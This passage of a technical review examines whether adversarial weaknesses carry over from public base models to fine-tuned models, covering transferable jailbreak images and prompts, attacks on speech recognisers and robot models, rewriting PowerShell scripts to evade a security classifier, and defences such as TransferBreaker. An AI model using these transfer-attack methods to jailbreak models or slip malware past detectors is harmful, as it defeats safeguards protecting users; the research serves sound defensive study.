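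The remaining 32 percentage points might reflect inheritance, or A might produce perturbations that transfer well to any model. The second column helps separate these explanations. B's perturbations beat A's there by 20 percentage points, so each surrogate is the better one for attacking its own descendant. The average of the two advantages, 26 percentage points, estimates the effect of descent. If the second column had been 58% for A's perturbations and 30% for B's, A would have been the better surrogate for both models, and the average advantage would have been 2 percentage points, even with the same first column.

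If A is a transformer and B a convolutional network, those 26 points reflect inherited architecture as well as inherited weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, B should have the same architecture and pretraining data as A but a different random initialization. Pretraining a second SAM would take a lot of compute, so a first test would probably use smaller models.

The results for each image are also worth reporting. An average of 62% could mean that fine-tuning preserved the whole sampled region for 62 of 100 images and removed it for the rest, or that it removed 38% of the region for every image, leaving 124 of the 200 points for each image working. In the first case, all the points for an image succeed or fail together, so 20,000 points from 100 images are no more informative than 100 points, and the standard error on the 62% is about 5 percentage points.

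### Studies that come close

Work on detecting stolen models already uses unrelated models as a control. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines a "Uniqueness Score" for adversarial examples computed on a base model. The score is the difference between how well the examples work on pruned copies of the base model, which have had some weights removed, and how well they transfer to unrelated models. In the invented table, the nearest equivalent is the difference between 62% and 35% in the top row.

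*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* reports results for both CIFAR-10 classifiers derived from a source model and classifiers trained independently. An adversarial example succeeds when a classifier gives it the same wrong label as the source model does.

| Budget, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Success on derived models | Success on independent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
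| 0.01 (about 2.6 levels out of 255) | 85% | 42% |
| 0.15 (about 38 levels) | 98% | 75% |

The gap shrinks from 43 points to 23 as the perturbation budget grows, because large perturbations fool almost any model trained on similar data. A test of inheritance that uses a large budget could therefore miss a difference that is obvious at a small budget.

The derived models in the table learned only from the source's labels. The paper also reports that the examples kept working after all the source's layers were fine-tuned, but only for the same task. The search itself favours inheritance, because it uses 18 derived and 18 independent models to find examples that fool the derived models but not the independent ones. Examples from an earlier method, IPGuard, which looks for points near the source's decision boundary, succeeded on 17.6% of derived models and 16.3% of independent ones. The way a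 researcher picks examples can therefore create or hide a difference between the two groups. Drawing random points from a region, without reference to other models, avoids this problem.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compare whole subspaces. For each classifier of small clothing images, they computed as many universal perturbations as an image has pixels. They then found the source model's principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which its perturbations are most concentrated. If $E_m$ is the sum of the squared components of a model's perturbations along direction $m$, the mismatch between a suspect model and the source is

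$$\sum_m \big(E_m^{\text{suspect}} - E_m^{\text{source}}\big)^2.$$

Models copied from the source's answers had about a third of the mismatch of models trained independently on the same kind of data. This is good evidence that descent from a source model affects more than a few isolated points. But the measure uses squaring, which removes the sign, so it counts a harmful perturbation the same as its reverse, which may be harmless. It also compares subspaces without testing whether any particular perturbation fools both models. Because the copies learned from the source's outputs, the result does not show what happens when a model inherits weights and then learns a new task.

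Among the studies of fine-tuned foundation models, the one by Pulfer and colleagues has the best controls because it also includes separately pretrained encoders. But they used only one perturbation per image, so the results don't show how much of a region remains after fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues tested several points from each region, but they used SAM as the surrogate for every attack in their comparison. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated encoder, and recording whether each point makes both SAM and the fine-tuned model fail, would provide most of the missing evidence.

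## When fine-tuning keeps, weakens or creates vulnerability

Some perturbations that make the base model fail still work after fine-tuning, and others stop working. A weakness that survives fine-tuning is called inherited and lies in both $V_b(x)$ and $V_t(x)$, as defined earlier. Fine-tuning can also make a model fail on inputs that the base model handles correctly. Such a weakness is called acquired and lies only in $V_t(x)$.

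In published tests, fine-tuned models keep anywhere from most of the base model's weakness to none that an ordinary attack can find.

### Speech recognisers

Inheritance is strongest in speech recognition. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public recognisers for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of speech per language. They then computed noise on each public model and added it to the test recordings. The table averages the results over the twelve combinations of model and language.

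| Average error (%) | Clean recordings | Attacked recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words, base models | 24.5 | 136.0 |
| Words, fine-tuned models | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Characters, base models | 6.7 | 75.2 |
| Characters, fine-tuned models | 4.3 | 48.3 |

The word error rate is

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript, $S$ the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words and $I$ the number of extra words. A recogniser can add any number of extra words, so the rate can exceed 100%. In one Polish example, a recogniser broke three words into five fragments, none of them correct. That counts as three wrong words and two extra ones, for an error rate of 5/3, or 167%.

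The character error rate applies the same formula to characters. One wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong, so a model can get most words wrong and still get about half the characters right, as the fine-tuned models did under attack.

Whisper bases each piece of its transcript on the pieces before it, so an early error can grow into endless repetition or a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. The other two recogniser designs, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, produce an output for each short slice of audio, which keeps errors local. Both kinds inherited the weakness, and average word error under attack was between 83% and 100% for each of the four fine-tuned models.

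Noise alone does not explain the damage. Nafez and colleagues also mixed a babble of voices into the Polish recordings, with about 16 times the energy of the adversarial noise. The babble raised the word error rate of three fine-tuned models by 3 to 10 points, while the adversarial noise raised it by 74 to 77 points.

More fine-tuning data made little difference. In a separate experiment, Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Between the first test, after 30 hours, and the last, word error under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%. Word error on clean recordings also fell, so the improvement may partly reflect better speech recognition in general rather than greater resistance to attack. Very small datasets gave similar results. Whisper Medium's word error under attack was 96.3% after fine-tuning on about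 2.5 hours of Finnish and 94.3% after 2.3 hours of Vietnamese.

The attacker has an advantage here because the base model already does the same task as the fine-tuned one, the attacker has the correct transcript, and any wrong transcript counts as a success. Nafez and colleagues describe the attack as nearly as strong as one with full access to the private model, but they tested full access only on models trained with a defence, so the comparison is missing for ordinary fine-tuned models. They ran each experiment once because repeated training was too expensive, although a rise in error this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

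### Images that stop working after fine-tuning

The evidence from vision-language models is more mixed. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models, looking for single images that would jailbreak many of them, or get them to comply with requests they had learned to refuse. Images that worked on one model rarely worked on another, even though adversarial images often transfer between classifiers.

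Models that started from identical weights were a partial exception. Some images still worked after one model had trained on additional data, or for longer on the same data. But no image transferred between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. In two-stage training, developers usually train the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model alone before training the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends critically on how image features enter the language model.

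In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed this up by varying which parts of a model they fine-tuned. They trained four versions of Qwen2-VL, a public vision-language model, on the same 3,927 examples of safe reasoning, then tested attack images made on the public model against them. For the 7-billion-parameter size, the table shows the share of 520 harmful requests for which the answer began the way the attacker intended.

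| Parts updated in fine-tuning | Ordinary search, budget 64 (%) | Ordinary search, no limit (%) | Simulated Ensemble Attack, no limit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 97.18 | 98.78 | 99.68 |
| Language model | 70.83 | 43.14 | 93.08 |
| Language model and connecting layer | 65.26 | 46.34 | 92.63 |
| Language model and image encoder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 89.23 |
| All parts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 86.54 |

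Updating the connecting layer made little difference, but updating the image encoder stopped the ordinary adversarial images from working at all, so they evidently depended on the encoder's exact weights. The Simulated Ensemble Attack (SEA) searches for an image that still works when the encoder's weights are varied randomly around their public values. Xia and colleagues used the same reasoning in their gradient robust loss, but SEA varies the weights themselves.

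The zeros in the table therefore reflect the limits of the ordinary search. The fine-tuned model still had weaknesses that an attacker could find using the public weights. The same may be true of the fully fine-tuned image encoders that Pulfer and colleagues studied.

SEA's advantage does not come from the image alone, because the attack also adds text to each request. Four results on the fully fine-tuned model separate the two parts:

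- The text without an adversarial image succeeded on 1.92% of requests.
- The text with an image made without varying the weights also succeeded on 1.92%.
- SEA without the added text succeeded on 17.69%.
- The complete attack succeeded on 86.54%.

An image made on the fixed weights thus added nothing to the text's effect, while the complete attack did far more than either part alone. The attack also sets no limit on how much an image may change, so the images need not look natural, and the high rates are weak evidence about small perturbations.

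An answer can begin as the attacker intended and still be harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how often the fully fine-tuned model continued a passage with toxic text, this time using only the images. One automatic classifier flagged 5.35% of continuations with no attack, 0.92% with an unlimited image from the ordinary search, and 49.46% with SEA's image. SEA's image therefore has a substantial effect on its own, although the complete attack also relies on the text.

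SEA's images worked poorly on Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to Qwen2-VL, and on GPT-4o. This fits the idea that the attack exploits inherited weights, although both models also differ from Qwen2-VL in design and training data.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

In one of these experiments, fine-tuning also created a new weakness. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on 205,000 general questions and answers about images, a dataset not designed to include harmful content. The share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse, without any attack, rose from 0.38% before fine-tuning to 45.38% after it.

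The general loss of safety makes transfer harder to measure. An image from the ordinary search, with a budget of 16, produced the intended opening on only 3.53% of requests, but the model failed to refuse 91.03%. It already answered 45.38% of requests without the image, so the general loss of safety accounts for about half of these answers, although Wang and colleagues attribute most of them to it. The rest could be a transferred weakness or a reaction to any strange image. A test with random noise would help to tell the two apart.

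### A robot model tested in the opposite direction

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, attacked robot models that plan a movement before making it. Their attack places a printed pattern in the scene, for example on a tablecloth, to make the robot carry out a task the attacker chose. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes that task.

Adversarial patterns made for a version of the robot model MolmoAct fine-tuned on RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, succeeded on 48.05% of attempts against that version and 18.39% against the pretrained version. Random noise patterns succeeded on about 1% of attempts in the main tests of MolmoAct, so a good part of the effect carried over.

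The patterns were transferred from the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one, but an attacker with only public weights has to craft patterns on the pretrained model and use them against the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues argue that such an attack is possible but do not measure it. The transfer rate can differ between the two directions, even though the jointly vulnerable region is the same for both. In the earlier linear example, the base model's step had 60% of the best possible effect on the target, while the target's step had 67% of the best possible effect on the base model.

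A robot that is bad at picking up objects will often fail at the attacker's task too. If the pretrained version is less skilled at these tasks than the fine-tuned one, some of the drop in attack success from 48.05% to 18.39% reflects lower skill rather than resistance to the attack.

*TRAP* also reports a fall from 33.10% to 9.20% for another robot model, InstructVLA. The two versions tested differ in whether they receive information about the robot's own state, so the comparison does not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

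### A model's own parent and unrelated parents

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight public chat models on five tasks each: two sets of general instructions, two of programming exercises and one of school mathematics. They generated jailbreak prompts on the public models, then compared how well prompts from a fine-tuned model's own parent worked against it with how well prompts from an unrelated public model did. Most studies of fine-tuned image models lack this comparison.

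Their success rate counts a prompt only if it works on both the source model and the fine-tuned one. It therefore measures joint failures directly, but it covers only one prompt per request, not a whole region.

When adversarial prompts were found with an ordinary search, those from a model's own parent transferred significantly better than those from unrelated parents. Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with PGP, a stronger attack they developed, and the model's own parent was again the best source in most cases. In one exception, prompts made on Qwen-7B worked better on a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek than on a fine-tuned version of Qwen-7B. Many pairs of unrelated models also had attack success rates above 60%.

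If fine-tuning had simply stopped a model from refusing, the model would be vulnerable to adversarial prompts regardless of which model they were developed on. Lost refusals therefore cannot explain why prompts developed on a model's own parent work better than others. But the parents differ in design, vocabulary and training data as well as in their weights, so this advantage cannot be attributed to inherited weights alone. Prompts also transfer between unrelated models at high rates, which suggests that chat models share weaknesses for other reasons too, perhaps because their developers train them to refuse in similar ways.

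The ordinary search gives a cleaner comparison than PGP, because PGP learns from other fine-tuned versions of the source model. When the target was also fine-tuned from that source, PGP has already learned from models closely related to the target.

The next table averages success over the eight parents and their fine-tuned versions.

| Search | Model used to make the prompts | Success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
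| Ordinary | Fine-tuned model itself | 49.8 |
| Ordinary | Public parent | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, with the weight variation from SEA | Public parent | 25.2 |
| PGP | Public parent, with help from the target's siblings | 75.9 |

So an ordinary attacker with only the public weights did a little under half as well as one with the private weights. Randomly varying the weights helped by only about 3 points, although it had been essential for images. PGP did better than the ordinary search did with full access, so 49.8% is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

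### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the public model's internal representations can be used to predict transfer. They trained a linear classifier on the representations of prompts they had made on the public model, to predict which prompts would also work on fine-tuned versions. They then tested the classifier on a fine-tuned model they had not used to train it. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose through the layers and levelled off at about 75% from the 15th layer onward. Accuracy held up even when the test model was fine-tuned on mathematics and the models used to train the classifier were not.

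The 75% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of the test prompts transferred. With the ordinary search, prompts from this model succeeded on 24.4% of requests in the main comparison. If the classifier's test set had the same proportion, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if half the prompts transferred. The rise in accuracy with depth suggests that the classifier learned something, but a measure that accounts for the share of prompts that transferred would be more convincing.

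Using the predictions in an attack provides better evidence. With the same kind of gradient-based search, PGP raised the average attack success rate on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B from 24.4% to 56.6%. Some of that gain may not come from the predictions, because PGP also changes how the search measures success on the public model.

### A weakness the base model did not share

In the clearest case of an acquired weakness, the fine-tuned model kept the base model's internal mechanisms but began to use them differently. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, studied Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted for security work. The model had to classify scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language, as malicious or harmless.

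The study first located the parts of the network responsible for the decision. These include four attention heads in layer 12, components that bring information from earlier in the input to the current position. Intervening on these four heads removed about 81% of the model's average margin in favour of "malicious" and changed its answer on 87 of 293 matched pairs of scripts. Llama uses the same early head and the same later layer but distributes the computation across more heads. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited this circuit and that fine-tuning concentrated it.

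The next step was to take malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly and rewrite them to look different but do the same thing, for example by changing the capitalisation of a command.

| Kind of rewrite | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct substitutions | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Commands rebuilt when the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changes of capitalisation | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

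In the misses that Fetterman examined most closely, the inherited heads still responded to the malicious content, but other computations before layer 13 then reversed their effect, so evidence of malice counted as evidence of harmlessness. Training had probably tied the usual spelling of certain commands too closely to the answer. An attacker who looked only for rewrites that fool Llama would have found none of these misses.

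Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either, because Foundation-Sec was right every time on 74 matched pairs of unaltered scripts, while Llama was right 95.3% of the time.

The choice of comparison model weakens the claim that fine-tuning created the vulnerability. Foundation-Sec was built from the base Llama 3.1 8B through further pretraining on security texts and then instruction tuning, but it was compared with Meta's own instruction-tuned version of that base model. Meta's instruction tuning may have added some robustness that the base model lacked. Testing the base model would settle this, though it may need a different form of prompt because it has not been instruction-tuned.

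Llama also leans more toward answering "malicious" than Foundation-Sec does. Its average margin on malicious scripts was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, and its mistakes on the unaltered scripts were mainly false alarms. A classifier that called everything malicious would catch every rewritten malicious script, so applying the same rewrites to harmless scripts would show how much of Llama's perfect record comes from this tendency.

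Sixteen of the 19 misses come from four groups of four scripts, in which every script fooled Foundation-Sec. Fetterman therefore treats the misses as leads for further testing, not as an estimate of how often such evasion works. The misses also depend on the prompt. Asking the model to judge a script's overall purpose eliminated the misses in one of these groups, but raised them from 5 to 12 on a set of 43 capitalisation changes.

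A developer can look for some acquired weaknesses without making any rewrites. Fetterman blanked out the command names in unaltered malicious scripts and measured the change in each model's confidence that the script was malicious. For one family of commands, confidence fell by 1.60 in Llama and rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec. A simple substitution in that family fooled Foundation-Sec on all four scripts. The test did not flag the other command family with consistent misses, so developers can use it to decide where to look first, but not to rule out weaknesses.

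### Factors that researchers have varied alone

These studies differ in too many ways to compare their rates directly, but a few of the tests change one factor while keeping the others nearly fixed.

| Factor | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of data | Nafez and colleagues, 30 to 1,000 hours of speech | Word error under attack fell 4 to 5 points |
| Parts updated | Wang and colleagues, with and without the image encoder | Success fell from 46% to 0% with the ordinary search, and from 93% to 87% with SEA |
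| Tuning method | Tan and colleagues, standard fine-tuning and LoRA | 75% and 77% success on average |
| Task | Tan and colleagues, five tasks on Llama 2 7B | Success between 66% and 78% |
| Attack goal | Wang and colleagues, two ways of scoring the same answers | 4% gave the intended opening, 91% did not refuse |

The amount of training seems to matter less than which weights it changes. Fine-tuning on a thousand hours of speech left most of the speech recognisers' weakness in place, while fine-tuning on fewer than 4,000 examples stopped the ordinary adversarial images when training also updated the image encoder. LoRA and full fine-tuning left models about equally exposed to DTA, but Pulfer and colleagues found a large difference between the two methods. Tan and colleagues found that PGP's success stayed largely stable when they changed the learning rate and the number of passes through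 the data.

Hours of data and learning rates are only indirect measures of how far the weights moved. A more direct test would use models partway between the base weights $\theta_b$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_t$:

$$\theta(s) = \theta_b + s\,(\theta_t - \theta_b), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

At $s = 0$ this is the base model, and at $s = 1$ it is the fine-tuned one. Testing the same perturbations at several values of $s$ would change the distance from the base model while keeping the attack, the data and the direction of change fixed. The intermediate models would first need to be checked on clean inputs, since some may work badly even without an attack.

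**Distance between data sets.** For chat models, the subject of the fine-tuning data made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. On Llama 2 7B, PGP succeeded on 69% of requests whether the model had been fine-tuned on general instructions or school mathematics. The attacks on SAM had different results on models fine-tuned for medical scans and for camouflaged animals, but those models also differed in other respects. Tan and colleagues' five tasks may all have left refusal, the behaviour under attack, about equally unchanged, because none was meant to teach it.

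Training that addresses the behaviour has more effect. When Tan and colleagues added training on human preferences, PGP's average success rate fell from 75% to 67%. Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on two data sets, one general and one about safety. Without the weight variation, their attack succeeded on 26.35% of requests after training on the general data and 1.92% after training on the safety data. With it, the rates were 91.15% and 86.54%, so the safety data gave much less protection against an attacker who allowed for changes in the encoder. The data sets also differ greatly in size, so the comparison only partly isolates the effect of their subject.

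The high error rates in speech may be partly due to the type of output, since a transcript has many words that can go wrong while a classifier gives one answer. None of these studies tested this by changing the type of output while keeping the fine-tuned encoder fixed. Pulfer and colleagues compared classification with segmentation, but only on an encoder that had not been fine-tuned. Repeating that comparison on a fully fine-tuned encoder would separate the effect of the output type from the effect of the new weights.

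**Type of goal.** Any perturbation that produces one chosen wrong output also counts as producing a wrong output of any kind, so the region for a chosen failure is usually smaller than the region for any failure. The two scores in the table show how much the choice of goal can matter for the same answers. Attacks with a strict goal can still transfer, since SEA produced the intended opening on 86.54% of requests after full fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues tested only for errors of any kind. Trying to make the same recognisers transcribe one particular sentence would indicate how much of the difference between speech and images comes from the goal.

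## Reducing inherited vulnerability

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, perturbs the training inputs and teaches the model to give the correct answer anyway. It usually prepares the model for any perturbation within a set size limit. If a fine-tuned model inherits a particular region of weakness from its base model, training on that region alone should work better than standard adversarial training against an attacker who has only the base model. Trying this defence would therefore also test whether the region exists. Another option is to make the base model robust before fine-tuning.

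### What a robust encoder guarantees

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved how much robustness a frozen encoder passes on. Their model is $f(x) = W g(x)$, where $g$ is the pretrained encoder and $W$ is a single linear layer, the only part that learns the new task. They define the encoder's adversarial sensitivity on $n$ images as

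$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big\|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\big\|_2.$$

This is the average distance that an attacker can push the features, which is also what a feature-space attack tries to maximise. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the worst attack within the budget raises the average loss on those images by at most

$$2 \cdot \max_k \|W_k\|_2 \cdot s,$$

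where $W_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$. The bound holds for any task and any method of pretraining. To cover new images from the same source, the theorem adds a term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

The bound is loose. With an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was 0.98 and the longest row of $W$ had length 4.4. The bound on the increase in loss was therefore 8.6, but the attack raised the loss by only 0.74.

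A second theorem concerns single images. If the model assigns an image to class $y$, no allowed perturbation can change that label as long as the features always move by no more than

$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

For example, if class $y$ scores 5, the only other class scores 3 and the two rows are 4 apart, the features can move by up to 0.5 without changing the label. In the CIFAR-10 test, 13.4% of images met this condition, while 42.2% kept the correct label under attack. Both theorems require the true maximum movement of the features. Nern and colleagues estimated it with an attack, which can miss the worst perturbation, so the measured sensitivity does not give a strict guarantee.

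### Where the guarantee stops

The theorems cover a linear layer on a frozen encoder, but not nonlinear output networks such as SAM's mask decoder. A sensitivity measured on the public encoder also no longer applies once fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights. Nern and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on two robust encoders, and the table gives accuracy under an attack that uses the fine-tuned model's own weights. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of scenery.

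| Robust pretraining | New task | Sensitivity before tuning | Linear layer only (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 56.2 | 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 56.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 85.3 | 85.8 |

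Full fine-tuning destroyed most of the robustness in two of the CIFAR-100 cases but increased it in two of the ImageNet cases. This may be because the ImageNet encoder had little robustness to lose on the new tasks. Its sensitivity score was 1.27 on its pretraining images but 15.7 and 53.2 on the new tasks' images, which were small and had been enlarged. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score may mean the encoder needs fine-tuning, though six cases are too few to establish a rule.

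*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a more encouraging theoretical result for simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in the input. Robustness from adversarial pretraining can carry over to new tasks, while ordinary pretraining falls short of the best possible robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples. But these models adapt without changing their weights, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

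### An adversarially pretrained vision transformer

Zheng and colleagues tried their attack, DTA, on models fine-tuned from XCiT, a vision transformer that other researchers had adversarially pretrained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8. The attack succeeded on fewer than 30% of images after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45% after LoRA, compared with averages of 93% and 95% on models with ordinary pretraining. The comparison is not exact because XCiT also differs in design, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

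The LoRA models were almost 10 percentage points more vulnerable than the fully fine-tuned ones, although their clean accuracy was similar. This gap is better evidence that frozen weights preserve shared weaknesses than the earlier two-point gap, where both rates were close to 100%.

However, a low transfer rate can mean either that the fine-tuned models are still robust or that fine-tuning created weaknesses that an attack on the robust base model doesn't find. The drop from 42.2% to 3.9% in Nern and colleagues' tests shows that the second can happen. Attacking the fine-tuned XCiT models using their own weights would show which explanation is right.

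### Defences that leave the encoder alone

Many owners have to start from an ordinary base model and would prefer a cheap defence. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, tested several on a traffic-sign classifier, using the universal perturbations of AdvEncoder and PAP:

- Distorting each image before classification left AdvEncoder's success above 40%, even with the harshest settings of nineteen distortions. Mild fog or snow effects alone cut clean accuracy by over 50% on average.
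- Pruning had little effect on the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone. By then accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%.
- Adversarial training of the output layer alone left both attacks with an average success rate above 50%.

The last result fits the theory, since a new output layer cannot reduce how far the attacker pushes the features. Zhou and colleagues' defence, Gen-AF, therefore adversarially trains the encoder as well, but at a very low learning rate. It also adds a penalty that preserves the relative positions of clean images' features. It then uses clean images to retrain the layers that matter least for robustness.

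Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites figures for Gen-AF in which accuracy under attack rises from 35.58% to 62.28% while clean accuracy falls from 81.99% to 68.69%. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary base model often performs far worse than standard fine-tuning, even with small perturbations, and that the model begins to learn its new task only late in training.

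Adversarial fine-tuning can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025). Computing the training perturbations in a single step took about a quarter as long as the multi-step method. It reduced robustness by an average of only 0.39 percentage points at a perturbation budget of 4, and 1.39 at a budget of 8.

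### Training on the base model's perturbations

TransferBreaker, the defence for speech recognisers by Nafez and colleagues, tests the shared-region idea directly. It begins by computing perturbations on the frozen base model and training the private model to withstand them:

$$\delta_{\text{base}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_b(x+\delta, y), \qquad \min_{\theta_t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_t(x+\delta_{\text{base}}, y)\big].$$

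Here $L_b$ and $L_t$ are the losses of the base and private models, and $\theta_t$ are the private model's weights. Standard adversarial training uses the private model's own worst perturbation instead and recomputes it as the weights change.

For small perturbations, standard training reduces $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_1$, the rise in loss that the private model's own sign step would cause, while training on base perturbations reduces only $\varepsilon\, g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_b)$, the rise caused by the base model's sign step.

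The narrower goal is easier to reach, but a model that becomes immune to its base model's attack can also become more vulnerable to others. In the earlier linear example, the gradients were $g_b = (3, 1, -2)$ and $g_t = (2, -1, -2)$, and with a budget of 0.1 the base model's step raised the private model's loss by 0.3. Suppose training changes $g_t$ to $(2, -4, -2)$. The base model's step then has no effect, because $2 - 4 + 2 = 0$, but a sign step computed from the private model's own gradient raises the loss by 0.8, up from 0.5 before the change.

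### The feature penalty and the mixed perturbations

TransferBreaker adds a penalty on the encoder's features. If $h_b$ and $h_t$ are the features of the base and private models, each with $d$ numbers, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Nafez and colleagues tested a penalty that pulls the private model's features for attacked speech toward the base model's features for clean speech. The penalty helped, even though staying close to the public model could preserve its weaknesses. For Whisper Medium in Polish, it reduced word error under an attack built with the base model from 28.4% to 24.2%. Using the private model's own clean features as the reference instead gave a word error of 26.6%.

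The remaining part is meant to close the gap in the linear example. HybridGrad computes some of the training perturbations from both models' gradients. At step $j$ of $n$, the update direction is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma j}{n}\Big)\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|_1} + \frac{\gamma j}{n}\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1},$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$ and the same momentum and sign steps as before. With ten steps, the private model's share grows from 5% to 50%. The search starts in the base model's vulnerable set and moves toward perturbations that also work on the private model, the overlap written earlier as $V_b(x) \cap V_t(x)$.

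For each training example, the method chooses a base perturbation or a mixed one with equal probability. The total loss is

$$L_t(x, y) + 4\,L_t(x+\delta, y) + 2.5 \cdot \frac{1}{d}\big\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

### Results on speech

The table averages word error over the twelve combinations of model and language described earlier. The attack uses only the base model.

| Training | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
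| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3 | 42.8 |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 |

TransferBreaker worsens performance on clean speech by 2.5 points, less than standard adversarial training does, and protects much better. But it is slow to train. One pass through 30 hours of Polish speech with Whisper Medium took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 with standard adversarial training and 5.20 with TransferBreaker.

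Training on base perturbations alone tests the shared region more cleanly than the full method, which mixes several ideas. In Nafez and colleagues' results, word error under attack averages 27.3% across three models and three languages with this training, compared with 42.6% with standard adversarial training. Doubling the length of standard training barely narrowed the difference.

Part of this advantage comes from training and testing on perturbations from the same base model. But the advantage is not limited to one search method. When Nafez and colleagues used seven other attacks on the base model to test the full defence for Whisper Medium in Polish, the strongest raised the word error rate only from 24.2% to 26.0%. They did not test whether training on perturbations from an unrelated public recogniser would work as well. If it did, the benefit would not come from a region specific to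 the base model and its descendants.

### An attacker who repeats the defence

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can download the original base model, apply the same defence to it with other recordings, and compute perturbations on the defended copy. Nafez and colleagues tested this attack with audiobook recordings in place of the owner's data. The table shows word error for Whisper Medium in Polish, including under an attack that uses the private weights. A dash means they did not report the figure for this model and language.

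| Training | Clean (%) | Base-model attack (%) | Defence-aware attack (%) | Private weights (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9 | 44.0 | – | 57.0 |
| Base perturbations | 11.0 | 22.4 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Base perturbations and penalty | 10.8 | 19.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Base and mixed perturbations | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.8 | – |
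| Full TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 | 57.5 |

Training on base perturbations alone protects very well against the base model's attack but much less well against the other two, as the linear example suggests. This supports the idea that the shared region is a distinct part of the private model's weaknesses, which training can reduce while leaving much of the rest. The mixed perturbations cut word error by about 12 points under the defence-aware attack but raise it by 6 points under the base model's attack. The penalty reverses most of that increase.

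Even so, the defence-aware attacker raises word error from 24.2% to 44.1%. An ordinary fine-tuned model does far worse even under a simpler attack. But the defence-aware attack nearly eliminates TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training. Across three models in Polish and Portuguese, word error under this attack averaged 43.1% for TransferBreaker and 45.0% for standard adversarial training. With only one training run per model, the 1.9-point difference could be chance.

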